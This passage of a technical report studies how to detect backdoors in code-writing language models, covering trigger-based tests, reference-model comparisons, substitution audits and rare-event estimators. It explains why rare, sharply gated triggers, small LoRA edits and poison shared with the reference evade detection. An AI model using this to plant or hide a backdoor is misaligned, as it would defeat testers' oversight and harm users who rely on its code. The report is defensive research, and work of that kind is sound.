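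The firm also criticises tests that run each prompt only once, because one run shows only one of the answers the model might give. It claims, without giving a source, that such tests are the default in most corporate procurement. The criticism is fair when a tester wants to judge one particular prompt, but not when the tester is averaging over many tasks, where new tasks are usually more useful than repeats.

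Booz Allen sells technology services to the US government and promotes its own platform for testing models. Its report recommends banning untrusted models, including Chinese ones, from government and critical infrastructure work, and says the firm has invested in the tools needed to evaluate them.

### Hirundo's experiment

In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) describes a test in which the AI company Hirundo focused almost entirely on one task. Hirundo asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build a web service where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. It generated 190 applications for each of three customers: a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. Another 380 were for a football fan club or for no named customer.

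The task came from BaxBench, which attacks each application while it is running. Hirundo counted an application as hackable if at least one attack worked. This scoring has an advantage over a judge because the ready-made attacks are the same whoever the customer is.

Uren (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that 70% of the applications for the US contractor failed, compared with 59% of those for the Chinese contractor, and calls the difference statistically significant. With 190 applications in each group, z is about 2.2, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. That passes a 5% threshold for one comparison, but Hirundo's announcement features three gaps. Correcting for three comparisons lowers the threshold to 1.7%, which this result would narrowly miss.

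Independent runs of one prompt avoid the clustering problem if the conclusion is only about that prompt, but they are very weak evidence about other coding tasks. Hirundo may have found a gap specific to login services or to the phrase "a US defense contractor". Uren also points out that even the better result was poor, since more than half of the applications for the Chinese contractor failed.

Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that the gaps disappeared. With 190 applications in each group, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about ten percentage points either way, so the altered model could still have a gap of several points. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, and the article promotes both the service and the altered model.

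Luria presents the result as the first proof that the behaviour is in a model's weights. But CrowdStrike had already run DeepSeek-R1's weights without any outside filter, so if the gap it measured is real, it must also come from the weights. Finding the cause in the weights doesn't show that anyone put it there on purpose, because weights also store associations that a model learns by accident during training.

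### A gap is not proof of a backdoor

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official political positions may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which affected its code. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intentional flaws and did not see the models inserting backdoors.

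Others have described the results in stronger terms. Luria calls the two earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors". A policy brief from FDD, a Washington think tank, is titled *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), although CrowdStrike thought intent unlikely.

Tom's Hardware mentions one less sinister explanation, that the training data probably contains far more material useful to programmers in the United States than to programmers in Tibet. A tester could check this by adding places that are equally obscure but politically neutral. If code for a bank in the Faroe Islands is as weak as code for a bank in Tibet, politics is probably not the cause. Comparing a control system in Tibet with one in no stated place would also help, because the published comparison changes both the industry and the location.

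The size of the gap does not establish whether a backdoor caused the Tibet result. A backdoor would need to activate about 10% of the time to raise the rate from the 19% baseline to 27.2%, and published backdoors have activated both more and less often than that. The kind of flaw is more informative. A general decline in quality would produce many different mistakes, whereas a planted payload would often produce the same unusual one. CrowdStrike's description of a web application for Uyghurs is closer to a general decline. The model left out session management and authentication, and in 35% of attempts it also stored passwords insecurely or without hashing.

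If a model reliably writes less secure code in the context where an organisation works, the organisation has a reason to reject it, even without knowing whether the weakness is deliberate.

### Applying the design to an acceptance test

The method needs few responses when the backdoor is reliable and the tester has guessed the trigger. If the trigger phrase raises the share of insecure responses from 19% to 75%, about 21 responses per configuration are enough, even after correcting for 120 comparisons. If the backdoor activates only 1.4% of the time and its payload resembles an ordinary flaw, the tester needs about 47,000 responses per configuration.

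An organisation with 770 projects could take the opening comment from one file in each project and place it above the same 26 coding tasks. This test takes about 20,000 responses and, after correction for 770 comparisons, has roughly an 80% chance of finding a comment that raises the insecure rate from 19% to 75%. The larger number of comparisons adds only five responses per configuration. Because every comment appears with the same tasks, projects that naturally contain riskier code do not cause false alarms.

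The tester still has to include the right detail. The 120 phrases CrowdStrike added all described the customer or the setting, so none would have activated a backdoor triggered by a licence notice. Moving a detail into a new task can also fail to reproduce the trigger. Heron's opening comment would activate a backdoor triggered by that exact comment, but not necessarily one triggered by the project's function names, file layout and coding style. To test for the second kind, the tester has to keep the real Heron files and change what surrounds them, without knowing which of the files' many features make up the trigger.

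## Comparing the model with a trusted reference

A tester can compare the model's output with that of a reference model, which the organisation believes is free of the backdoor. Unlike comparing the model with itself, this doesn't require guessing the trigger. How much it helps depends on how closely the two models ought to agree.

### Three kinds of reference

The closest reference is the original of a model presented as an exact copy, such as a well-known model downloaded from somebody else's page. An organisation that has both sets of weights can compare them without sampling, by computing a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short string that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256, so equal hashes show that the files are identical. This check would catch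 a backdoor planted in fewer than ten neurons, even if no payload appeared in a million test outputs from the altered model.

The hash has to come from the publisher through a channel the attacker can't alter, and the check has to cover every file that affects the output. Storing the weights at lower precision changes the hash, so an organisation that wants a smaller version should check the original files and do the conversion itself.

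Users of a model on a provider's server can't hash its weights. If the provider agrees, it can instead run the model in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that can certify which code and weights it is running. When Cai, Shi and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), throughput fell by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one.

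The natural reference for a fine-tuned model is its base model. Their hashes and many of their outputs will differ because fine-tuning changes the weights. The comparison can reveal only what fine-tuning changed, so it can miss a backdoor inherited from the base model.

The organisation can also use an unrelated model from another developer as the reference. This model is less likely to share the backdoor, but it will write different code for almost every task. How often clean models write insecure code also varies by far more than a rare backdoor would add, so comparing total flaw counts with an unrelated model's is useless for finding a rare trigger.

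### The limit that remains with a perfect reference

Suppose the model under test behaves exactly like the reference on every context without the trigger, and the tester draws n contexts at random. The probability that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. In that case, the outputs have the same distribution as the reference's, so no test can tell the two models apart.

To turn this into a bound, split the detection probability, which statisticians call power, into two parts:

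power = P(reject, and no context has the trigger) + P(reject, and at least one does)

The first part is the same for a clean model that matches the reference everywhere, so it can't exceed the test's false-alarm rate, α. The second can't exceed the chance that the sample contains the trigger. Therefore:

power ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

The proof holds for any statistic, any scorer and any number of completions per context. With a trigger in 0.13% of contexts and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on 164 contexts has at most a 24% chance of detecting the backdoor, and a test on 1,000 has at most a 78% chance. A 95% chance requires at least 1,771 contexts, or at least 2.3 million if the trigger occurs once in a million contexts. Even with a perfect reference, the number of contexts needed grows in proportion to the trigger's rarity.

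Hashing avoids this limit because it checks the weights, which differ even where the outputs agree. The limit also doesn't apply to a backdoor that leaks, because the two models' outputs then differ on contexts without the trigger.

### Running both models on the same contexts

A reference can remove much of the noise from ordinary flaws. This noise makes the required sample grow with 1/ρ² when a tester counts flaws in two independent samples. As in the within-model comparison, the tester should give both models the same tasks. The tester can then set aside every context on which they agree.

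If the two models write identical text on every context without the trigger and different text on every context with it, a single difference is enough to reject the model. For a trigger in 0.13% of contexts, testing 1,771 contexts gives a 90% chance of including the trigger at least once, which takes 3,542 completions across the two models. Counting flaws in independent samples took 2.54 million completions from each model. The tester also doesn't need a scorer, because any change in the text counts. But models agree this closely only when one is a near-exact copy of the other, and a tester with access to both sets of weights could compare their hashes more quickly.

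Now suppose the model is a fine-tuned version of the reference and, apart from the backdoor, fine-tuning changes the security verdict in 5% of contexts. Half of these changes introduce a flaw and half remove one. If the baseline insecure rate is 20% and the backdoor always activates, the payload introduces a flaw in another 0.104% of contexts.

The standard method for such data is McNemar's test. It compares the number of contexts in which only the tested model's code is vulnerable with the number in which only the reference's code is. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection probability, the number of contexts is roughly:

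n ≈ 8.6 × d / [ρa(1 − b)]²

Here d is the share of contexts in which the two verdicts differ for any reason. In the example, d is 5.1% and the test needs about 404,000 contexts. With two independent samples, d would be 32%. The table gives the results for other rates of harmless disagreement under the same assumptions.

| Harmless disagreement between the models | Contexts needed at ρ = 0.13% | Contexts needed at ρ = 0.01% |
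|---|---|---|
| None, with identical text | 1,771 | 23,025 |
| Verdicts differ in 0.1% of contexts | 16,000 | 1.4 million |
| Verdicts differ in 1% | 87,000 | 13 million |
| Verdicts differ in 5% | 404,000 | 67 million |
| Independent samples | 2.54 million | 428 million |

The number of samples needed approaches 1/ρ scaling only when harmless disagreements are no more common than the trigger. With 5% disagreement, pairing lets the test use about a sixth as many samples, but the number still grows with 1/ρ². The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning removes as many flaws as it adds. If it added flaws in 0.1% more contexts than it removed them from, the test could not distinguish a clean model from the backdoored one.

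The reference may be more useful for deciding which outputs to read. In a sample of 5,000 contexts, the fine-tuned model would write vulnerable code in about 1,005. The reference would write secure code in only about 130 of those 1,005, and roughly five of the fine-tuned model's outputs for those 130 would contain the payload. If several of the five share the same odd construction, a reviewer has a good chance of noticing it.

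### Matching the random choices and reading the probabilities

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so two copies of the same model will write different code for the same context. This weakens the pairing unless both copies make the same random choices. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make these choices match. Many systems add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If both models use the same random seed, they add the same numbers.

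When Karvonen and colleagues tested ways to check whether a provider was running the model it claimed, over 98% of tokens matched a trusted copy. But if each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, only 13% of 100-token completions would match throughout, and the two texts can diverge after one mismatch. To avoid this divergence, the researchers feed the provider's text into the trusted copy and check, token by token, what the copy would have chosen next. They record how far each token's score fell below the score of the copy's choice. Numerical noise mostly swaps tokens that were nearly tied, while a planted line should produce larger gaps. Checking a text this way is also often three to five times faster than generating it.

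Comparing token probabilities can reveal a difference that sampled text may not show. Suppose 0.13% of contexts trigger a backdoor, and it activates in 1.4% of completions in those contexts. Even if the payload is unmistakable, a tester who samples one completion per context needs about 127,000 contexts for a 90% chance of seeing it. But if the reference gives the payload's first token almost no chance, a rise to 1.4% is visible in every triggered context without having to sample the payload. The tester then needs only 1,771 contexts for the same 90% chance, but has to compare probabilities all the way through a completion to cover the point where the payload would start.

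Few providers allow this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned any token probabilities. Those endpoints returned them for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

### Tests built to catch a substituted model

Much of the research on comparing models by their output concerns providers who may cut costs without telling their customers. A provider might quantise the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or answer some requests with a cheaper one.

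Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester collects completions of the same prompts from the provider and from a reference, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets:

distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

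Two completions of the same prompt are similar if they have the same tokens in the same positions. If the model and the reference are identical, the expected distance between their sets of completions is zero. The researchers decided how large a distance was significant by repeatedly drawing both sets from the reference.

The test used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, with ten 50-token completions per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It did much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. A version of the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

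These changes affect almost every response. When a provider substitutes only some responses, the signal shrinks with the square of their share, because the statistic is a squared distance. Substituting 20% of responses therefore leaves only 4% of the full signal. Cai and colleagues mixed outputs from a quantised model into those of the original at that share and found that the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, the test had less than 20% power even when every output came from the quantised version, much lower than the median power that Gao and colleagues report.

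Later tests examine responses one at a time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each response from the provider among many from a local copy of the authentic model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how improbable each response is under the claimed model. It corrects for shifts that affect all the responses, such as a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness), then counts the responses that are still extreme.

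With 200 requests and 10% substitution, this count had a median power of 99% across 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. The two earlier tests had no power at 10% substitution in the short-response conditions where Mei and colleagues compared them. However, the new test almost never detected the previous release of the same model in long responses from the developer's own platform.

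### Why a rare trigger is harder to detect

If a provider substitutes another model's output for 10% of responses, a sample of 200 contains about 20 substituted responses. With a backdoor trigger of 0.13% prevalence, a sample of the same size contains 0.26 backdoored responses on average, and 77% of such samples contain none. Under the main conditions in *API-TAIL*, the test rejects a provider only when the number of extreme responses exceeds a threshold of five to eight. A backdoored completion may not count as extreme, because it is mostly ordinary code with one altered line, whereas a substituted response comes entirely from another model.

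The test by Gao and colleagues would be even worse for this purpose. Its 25 random prompts would have a 3% chance of including a trigger that appears in 0.13% of prompts, so by the bound above, the test's power could not exceed about 8%, however many completions it sampled for each prompt.

These tests could catch a backdoor without a triggered context if planting it also changed the model's output elsewhere. Ordinary training may cause such slight changes because it alters weights that the model uses for every task. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. After 42 training steps, their test already detected the change more than half the time.

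More sensitive tests need even less sampling. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to a model, asked for one token in reply and compared its probabilities over ten requests with those from an earlier version. They tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning.

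In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar results from text alone by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At the lowest sampling temperature, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. Five such prompts with three replies each were enough to detect a single fine-tuning step with an AUC of 0.87.

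If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, any such change is a reason to reject it or ask the provider for an explanation. If the model has been fine-tuned, the result is uninformative, since harmless fine-tuning would also produce it. The tests also can't identify what changed. The 2025 study lists backdoors among the possible causes, but its experiments covered only fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise.

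An attacker can also make smaller changes with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest alone. In one small model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step, and such changes were difficult to detect with any of the methods in the 2025 study. Neither study tested a backdoor planted by editing a few neurons.

### Numerical noise and other innocent differences

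A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when it chooses tokens without randomness. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a busy server processes requests in batches and may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a tiny numerical change can alter the chosen token when the leading candidates have similar probabilities.

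The effect on whole outputs can be large. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter model produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely token. Cai and colleagues compared several providers' outputs with those of a local copy on 100 prompts and found no exact match. A rule that rejects a model at the first difference in text would therefore reject almost every honest provider.

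Differences in settings also cause false alarms. Mei and colleagues calibrated their test against 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running each model. When they left settings that discourage repetition out of the calibration, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-response audits. Even with all of them included, it flagged a provider that adds its own standing instructions in 79% of short-response audits and 99% of long-response audits.

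An organisation that holds both sets of weights can avoid most of this noise by running both models on the same hardware with the same settings, one request at a time, using software that keeps the order of additions fixed. If it can't do this, it should first compare the reference with itself under the test conditions to measure how much disagreement noise alone produces. Noise that changes the security verdict in just 0.1% of contexts raises the sample needed to detect a trigger with 0.13% prevalence from 1,771 contexts to about 16,000.

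### Faults that the reference shares

Comparing a model with a reference cannot reveal a backdoor that the reference shares, because both models write the payload in the same contexts and the tester sees no difference. Even models from different developers can share a backdoor, since both may have trained on the same poisoned public code.

Engineers met a similar problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Voting works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 versions written from one specification and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. According to the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle, each version faced a million automated tests, and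 many failed in the same way on the same inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually very reliable, but that far more inputs than expected caused several to fail at once.

The result applied to one programming problem. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment examined only whether failures were statistically independent. It showed that multiplying the versions' failure rates together overstates the protection a second version gives, but a second version may still be useful.

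Language models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that, in one collection of 349, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

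None of these studies involved planted flaws or code, although Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same insecure logging code across model families. Shared ordinary mistakes help a paired comparison because they cancel out. They are a warning mainly because they suggest that models from different developers have learned from much of the same material, which could include poisoned files.

If there is a 20% chance that the reference shares the backdoor, no sample size can raise the detection probability above 80%, apart from false alarms. A second reference with the same risk would raise the limit to 96% if the two risks were independent. If both references learned from the same poisoned repository, the limit would stay at 80%.

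The organisation also cannot confirm by sampling that the reference is clean, because that takes as large a test as the one it wanted to avoid. Butler and Finelli make the same point about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming that such programs fail independently at very low failure rates.

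Models trained on the same poisoned data can learn different backdoors. For example, Rubel and colleagues' weak encryption backdoor worked well in their 2-billion-parameter model but hardly at all in their 6-billion-parameter one, so comparing the two on contexts containing the trigger would have shown a large gap.

If the organisation uses several references, it shouldn't decide by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. It is safer to inspect any context in which the tested model writes a flaw and at least one reference doesn't, though this means reading more outputs. The most useful extra reference is a model whose training data ended before the suspected poison could have appeared, even if it is older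 and weaker.

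## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

We cannot tell from a clean sample whether a model fails once in a billion completions or once in a trillion, because the sample would almost certainly contain no failures at either rate. Yet over a hundred billion completions, a model that fails once in a billion would write about 100 payloads, while one that fails once in a trillion would probably write none.

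Plain sampling records only whether each output contains the payload. Rare-event estimators also use other information, such as how close the model came to writing the payload. Some deal with failures that occur on very few inputs (low trigger prevalence), and others with failures that occur in very few of the outputs for one input (low activation rate).

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more often from the places where a failure is likely, then corrects for having done so. The tester replaces the original distribution of contexts, p, with a different one, q, known as the proposal. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x), its weight, instead of 1:

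estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all contexts that fail) / n

Suppose 1% of the files in a pool open with an unusual notice, and one in 100 of those files contains a trigger that always activates the backdoor. The trigger prevalence is then 0.01%. The tester draws half the sample from files with the notice, so each of these files has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other file has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A sample of 2,000 files would contain about ten payloads, giving an estimate of 10 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.01%, which matches the true prevalence. The variance per file is about 0.000002, compared with about 0.0001 under plain sampling, so plain sampling would need 50 times as many files for the same precision.

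The gain depends on guessing the right group. The table compares four designs, each with 2,000 contexts, assuming a true rate of 0.01% and a perfect scorer.

| Design | Payloads expected | Chance of seeing none | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.2 | 82% | 0.022% |
| Half from files with the notice, trigger among them | 10 | 0.004% | 0.003% |
| Half from files with the notice, trigger only in other files | 0.1 | 90% | 0.031% |
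| All from files with the notice, trigger only in other files | 0 | 100% | 0 |

In the third design, the estimate is correct on average, but it is usually zero, and a single payload would make it about ten times too high. In the fourth, the estimate is always zero because the proposal never reaches a triggering context. The standard error is also zero, so the tester cannot tell from the result that the estimate is wrong.

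### Searching the inputs of small models

Wu and Hilton used the model itself to build the proposal. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They tested estimators on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input, including strings of Python tokens. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per kind, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and let each estimator run the model about 65,536 times.

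One of the two importance-sampling methods starts with a batch of random inputs. It uses gradients to estimate which tokens would raise the target's score, makes those tokens more common in the next batch, and repeats the process. It then averages the weighted results. The other method takes a random walk, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs where the target scores highly. The random walk did better on the two larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

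The researchers scored each estimate with a loss that is zero when the estimate is exact. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the random walk and 2.62 for the best constant guess, which they treat as equivalent to plain sampling. The random walk's estimates were better but still rough. A single estimate 3.8 times too low would have a loss of 1.48, and one 5.3 times too low would have a loss of 2.62.

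Both methods require the model's weights, to compute gradients, and the probability of each input under the original distribution. That probability is easy to calculate for random tokens, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a real source file. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing the inputs from a second generative model instead, so that a tester could calculate their probabilities.

### Extrapolating from activations

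Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Their main method records the activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that matters for the target token, and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. About 65,000 inputs yield 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

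If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the failure, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes only about 32,000 runs to detect, but the method has no advantage over plain sampling if the failure depends on one part alone. In the experiments, the method's average loss on the four-layer model was 2.16, worse than either importance-sampling method. Adding samples reduced the loss only up to a point, and the researchers attribute this limit to the two parts not being independent.

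*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the recombination with a gradual search. The method fits a probability distribution to the activations and draws a large set of artificial activations from it. It discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the survivors, varies the copies slightly, and repeats with a stricter threshold. Multiplying the shares that survive each round gives the estimate. If half survived each time, 30 rounds would reach a probability of about one in a billion.

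Parulekar and Liu also changed how to score the estimators. Wu and Hilton's loss is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu's loss stays finite at zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. When it penalised both about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An organisation testing for backdoors would probably prefer that bias, since an underestimate could lead it to accept a bad model.

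The comparison used the same small models and single-token failures as the earlier paper, and it measured accuracy rather than speed-up over plain sampling. The results for the rarest events are also uncertain, because 4.3 billion runs contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. For these events, the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned zero. The new method avoids this by working on activations, which requires access to the model's internals. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu say that their method can't certify a model as safe.

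### Forecasting from the riskiest contexts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger models. It starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both give a safe answer when tried once, even though one has a 1% chance of failing and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

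Their method has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability, P, of every prompt in a test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln P).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to how the score rises as prompts become rarer.
4. Extend the line to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

For example, suppose one context in 100 has a payload probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the straight line means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of contexts. So even without having seen a failure, the tester can forecast a payload probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 contexts and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

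The researchers tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, mostly with prompts meant to elicit information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The forecasts extended to sets up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set.

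Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified sentence or keyword, which requires access to token probabilities. Counting any answer that contains the keyword doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the researchers had to sample 100 to 500 outputs per prompt to do it. They assumed that later prompts would come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and they warn that a small test set may not capture the behaviour of the most extreme prompts.

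### Rare outputs of a single prompt

Other methods estimate how often a model's answer to a single prompt will be harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The method requires access to the model's activations, which it alters to create a version that misbehaves more often. It then samples answers from that version and weights them to estimate the original model's rate. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas plain sampling with 500 answers would have a 95% chance of finding no failure that rare.

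In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) change how they divide the sampling effort without altering the model. They start many answers to the same prompt and pause after every few tokens. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the failure. They copy answers in the sparse groups and delete some in the crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. They then estimate the probability of failure by adding up the weights of the finished answers that fail. This estimate is correct on average however they form the groups.

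Whether the method needs fewer samples than plain sampling depends on how the groups are chosen. In one test, a 33-million-parameter model wrote children's stories, and the failure was a toxic story, which had a probability of about one in 80,000. The best version grouped unfinished stories by the model's activations at first and by a toxicity score later. Plain sampling would have needed 2.16 times as many samples to match its precision. It would have needed only 0.38 times as many to match grouping by the toxicity score throughout, and 0.18 times as many to match random grouping. Even with the best version, the estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself.

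The researchers also tested two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In three categories reported for Llama-3.1-8B, the best version's estimates were within 14% to 26% of the reference values. But these failures had probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, so plain sampling with the same 1,024 answers would probably have found them too.

Weighted ensemble sampling helps a tester who doesn't yet know what the payload looks like, because all the answers come from the original model and the tester can score them again for a different failure. Liu and colleagues prove that a proposal aimed perfectly at one failure gives zero probability to answers that only a broader definition would include. When they broadened the definition of a toxic story in one experiment, two methods that used such proposals underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while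 the weighted ensemble versions that used activations were within about 2%.

### Smooth failures and sharply gated ones

All these estimators need some sign that the model is getting closer to failure. Importance sampling on inputs needs input changes that raise the payload's probability, the forecasts need some contexts to be riskier than others, and extrapolation needs activations that move towards the failure. Weighted ensemble sampling works well only if some unfinished answers look more dangerous than the rest. A failure is smooth if its probability rises gradually, and sharply gated if the probability stays near zero until the whole trigger is present and then jumps.

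Suppose the trigger is three tokens at a known place in a file, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If each correct token measurably raises the payload's probability, a search can find the three tokens one at a time in at most 150,000 attempts. If nothing changes until all three are correct, the search may have to try all 1.25 × 10¹⁴ combinations.

A forecast can fail in the same way. Suppose the trigger occurs in 0.01% of contexts and makes the model produce the payload 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 contexts has about a 90% chance of containing no trigger. In a sample without the trigger, the payload's probability might be at least 10⁻⁹ in one context in 100 and at least 10⁻⁸ in one in 1,000. Extending the line predicts a probability of about one in two million for the riskiest of 100,000 contexts. But about ten of those 100,000 contexts would contain the trigger, and each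 of the ten would have a 90% chance of yielding the payload. The line is accurate only for contexts without the trigger, because the sample contained no others.

This conclusion about backdoors is an inference. None of these papers tested its estimator on a planted backdoor, and no such test seems to have been published elsewhere. Such a test would be straightforward, because the experimenter would know the trigger and could compare the estimate with the true rate.

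Studies show that a backdoor can be closely tied to its trigger, though some occasionally activate without it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration. On 5,000 ordinary requests, the false-activation rate for one 7-billion-parameter model was 1.2% with a one-word trigger and 0.1% with a four-word trigger. Even at 0.1%, plain sampling of about 3,000 ordinary requests would have a 95% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. But the results suggest that an attacker can make false activations rarer by using a longer trigger.

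Other backdoors may give no such warning. The one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, makes a model agree with a user's wrong answer only when the prompt begins with a particular phrase.

The estimators can start a search from near misses and move towards the full trigger, provided near misses are common enough to appear in the sample. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) distinguishes inputs with a slightly altered trigger that still activate the backdoor from inputs with no trigger on which the backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one. If near misses of either kind are common enough to produce payloads in the sample, plain sampling will also find the backdoor, as it would with the imprecise triggers described earlier. The estimators are therefore most useful when the sample contains near misses that raise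 the payload's probability but rarely produce one.

Activations could provide a signal even when the output doesn't change, but the tester has to know where to look. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Simple classifiers trained to read the language from the model's activations still identified the text as English through most of the later layers, even with the trigger present. An estimator based on those classifiers would detect no movement towards French until very late in the network.

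*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the same family of models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, and found features that responded to the trigger. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare the model's activations with and without it. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to identify the relevant features using only untriggered contexts.

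The methods for a single prompt are also limited because they help when the activation rate is very low, whereas a targeted backdoor usually has a high activation rate and a low trigger prevalence. Even a perfect estimate for a context without the trigger gives only the rate at which the model writes the payload there, which may be no higher than a clean model's.

The tester also has to define the failure before estimating its probability. Wu and Hilton point out that the definition could be broad, such as a second model answering "yes" when asked whether the code contains a bug. But if a clean model writes vulnerable code in 20% of completions, a rare-event estimator adds little. The estimator is useful only for a payload that clean models almost never write, and then the tester needs some idea of what the payload looks like.

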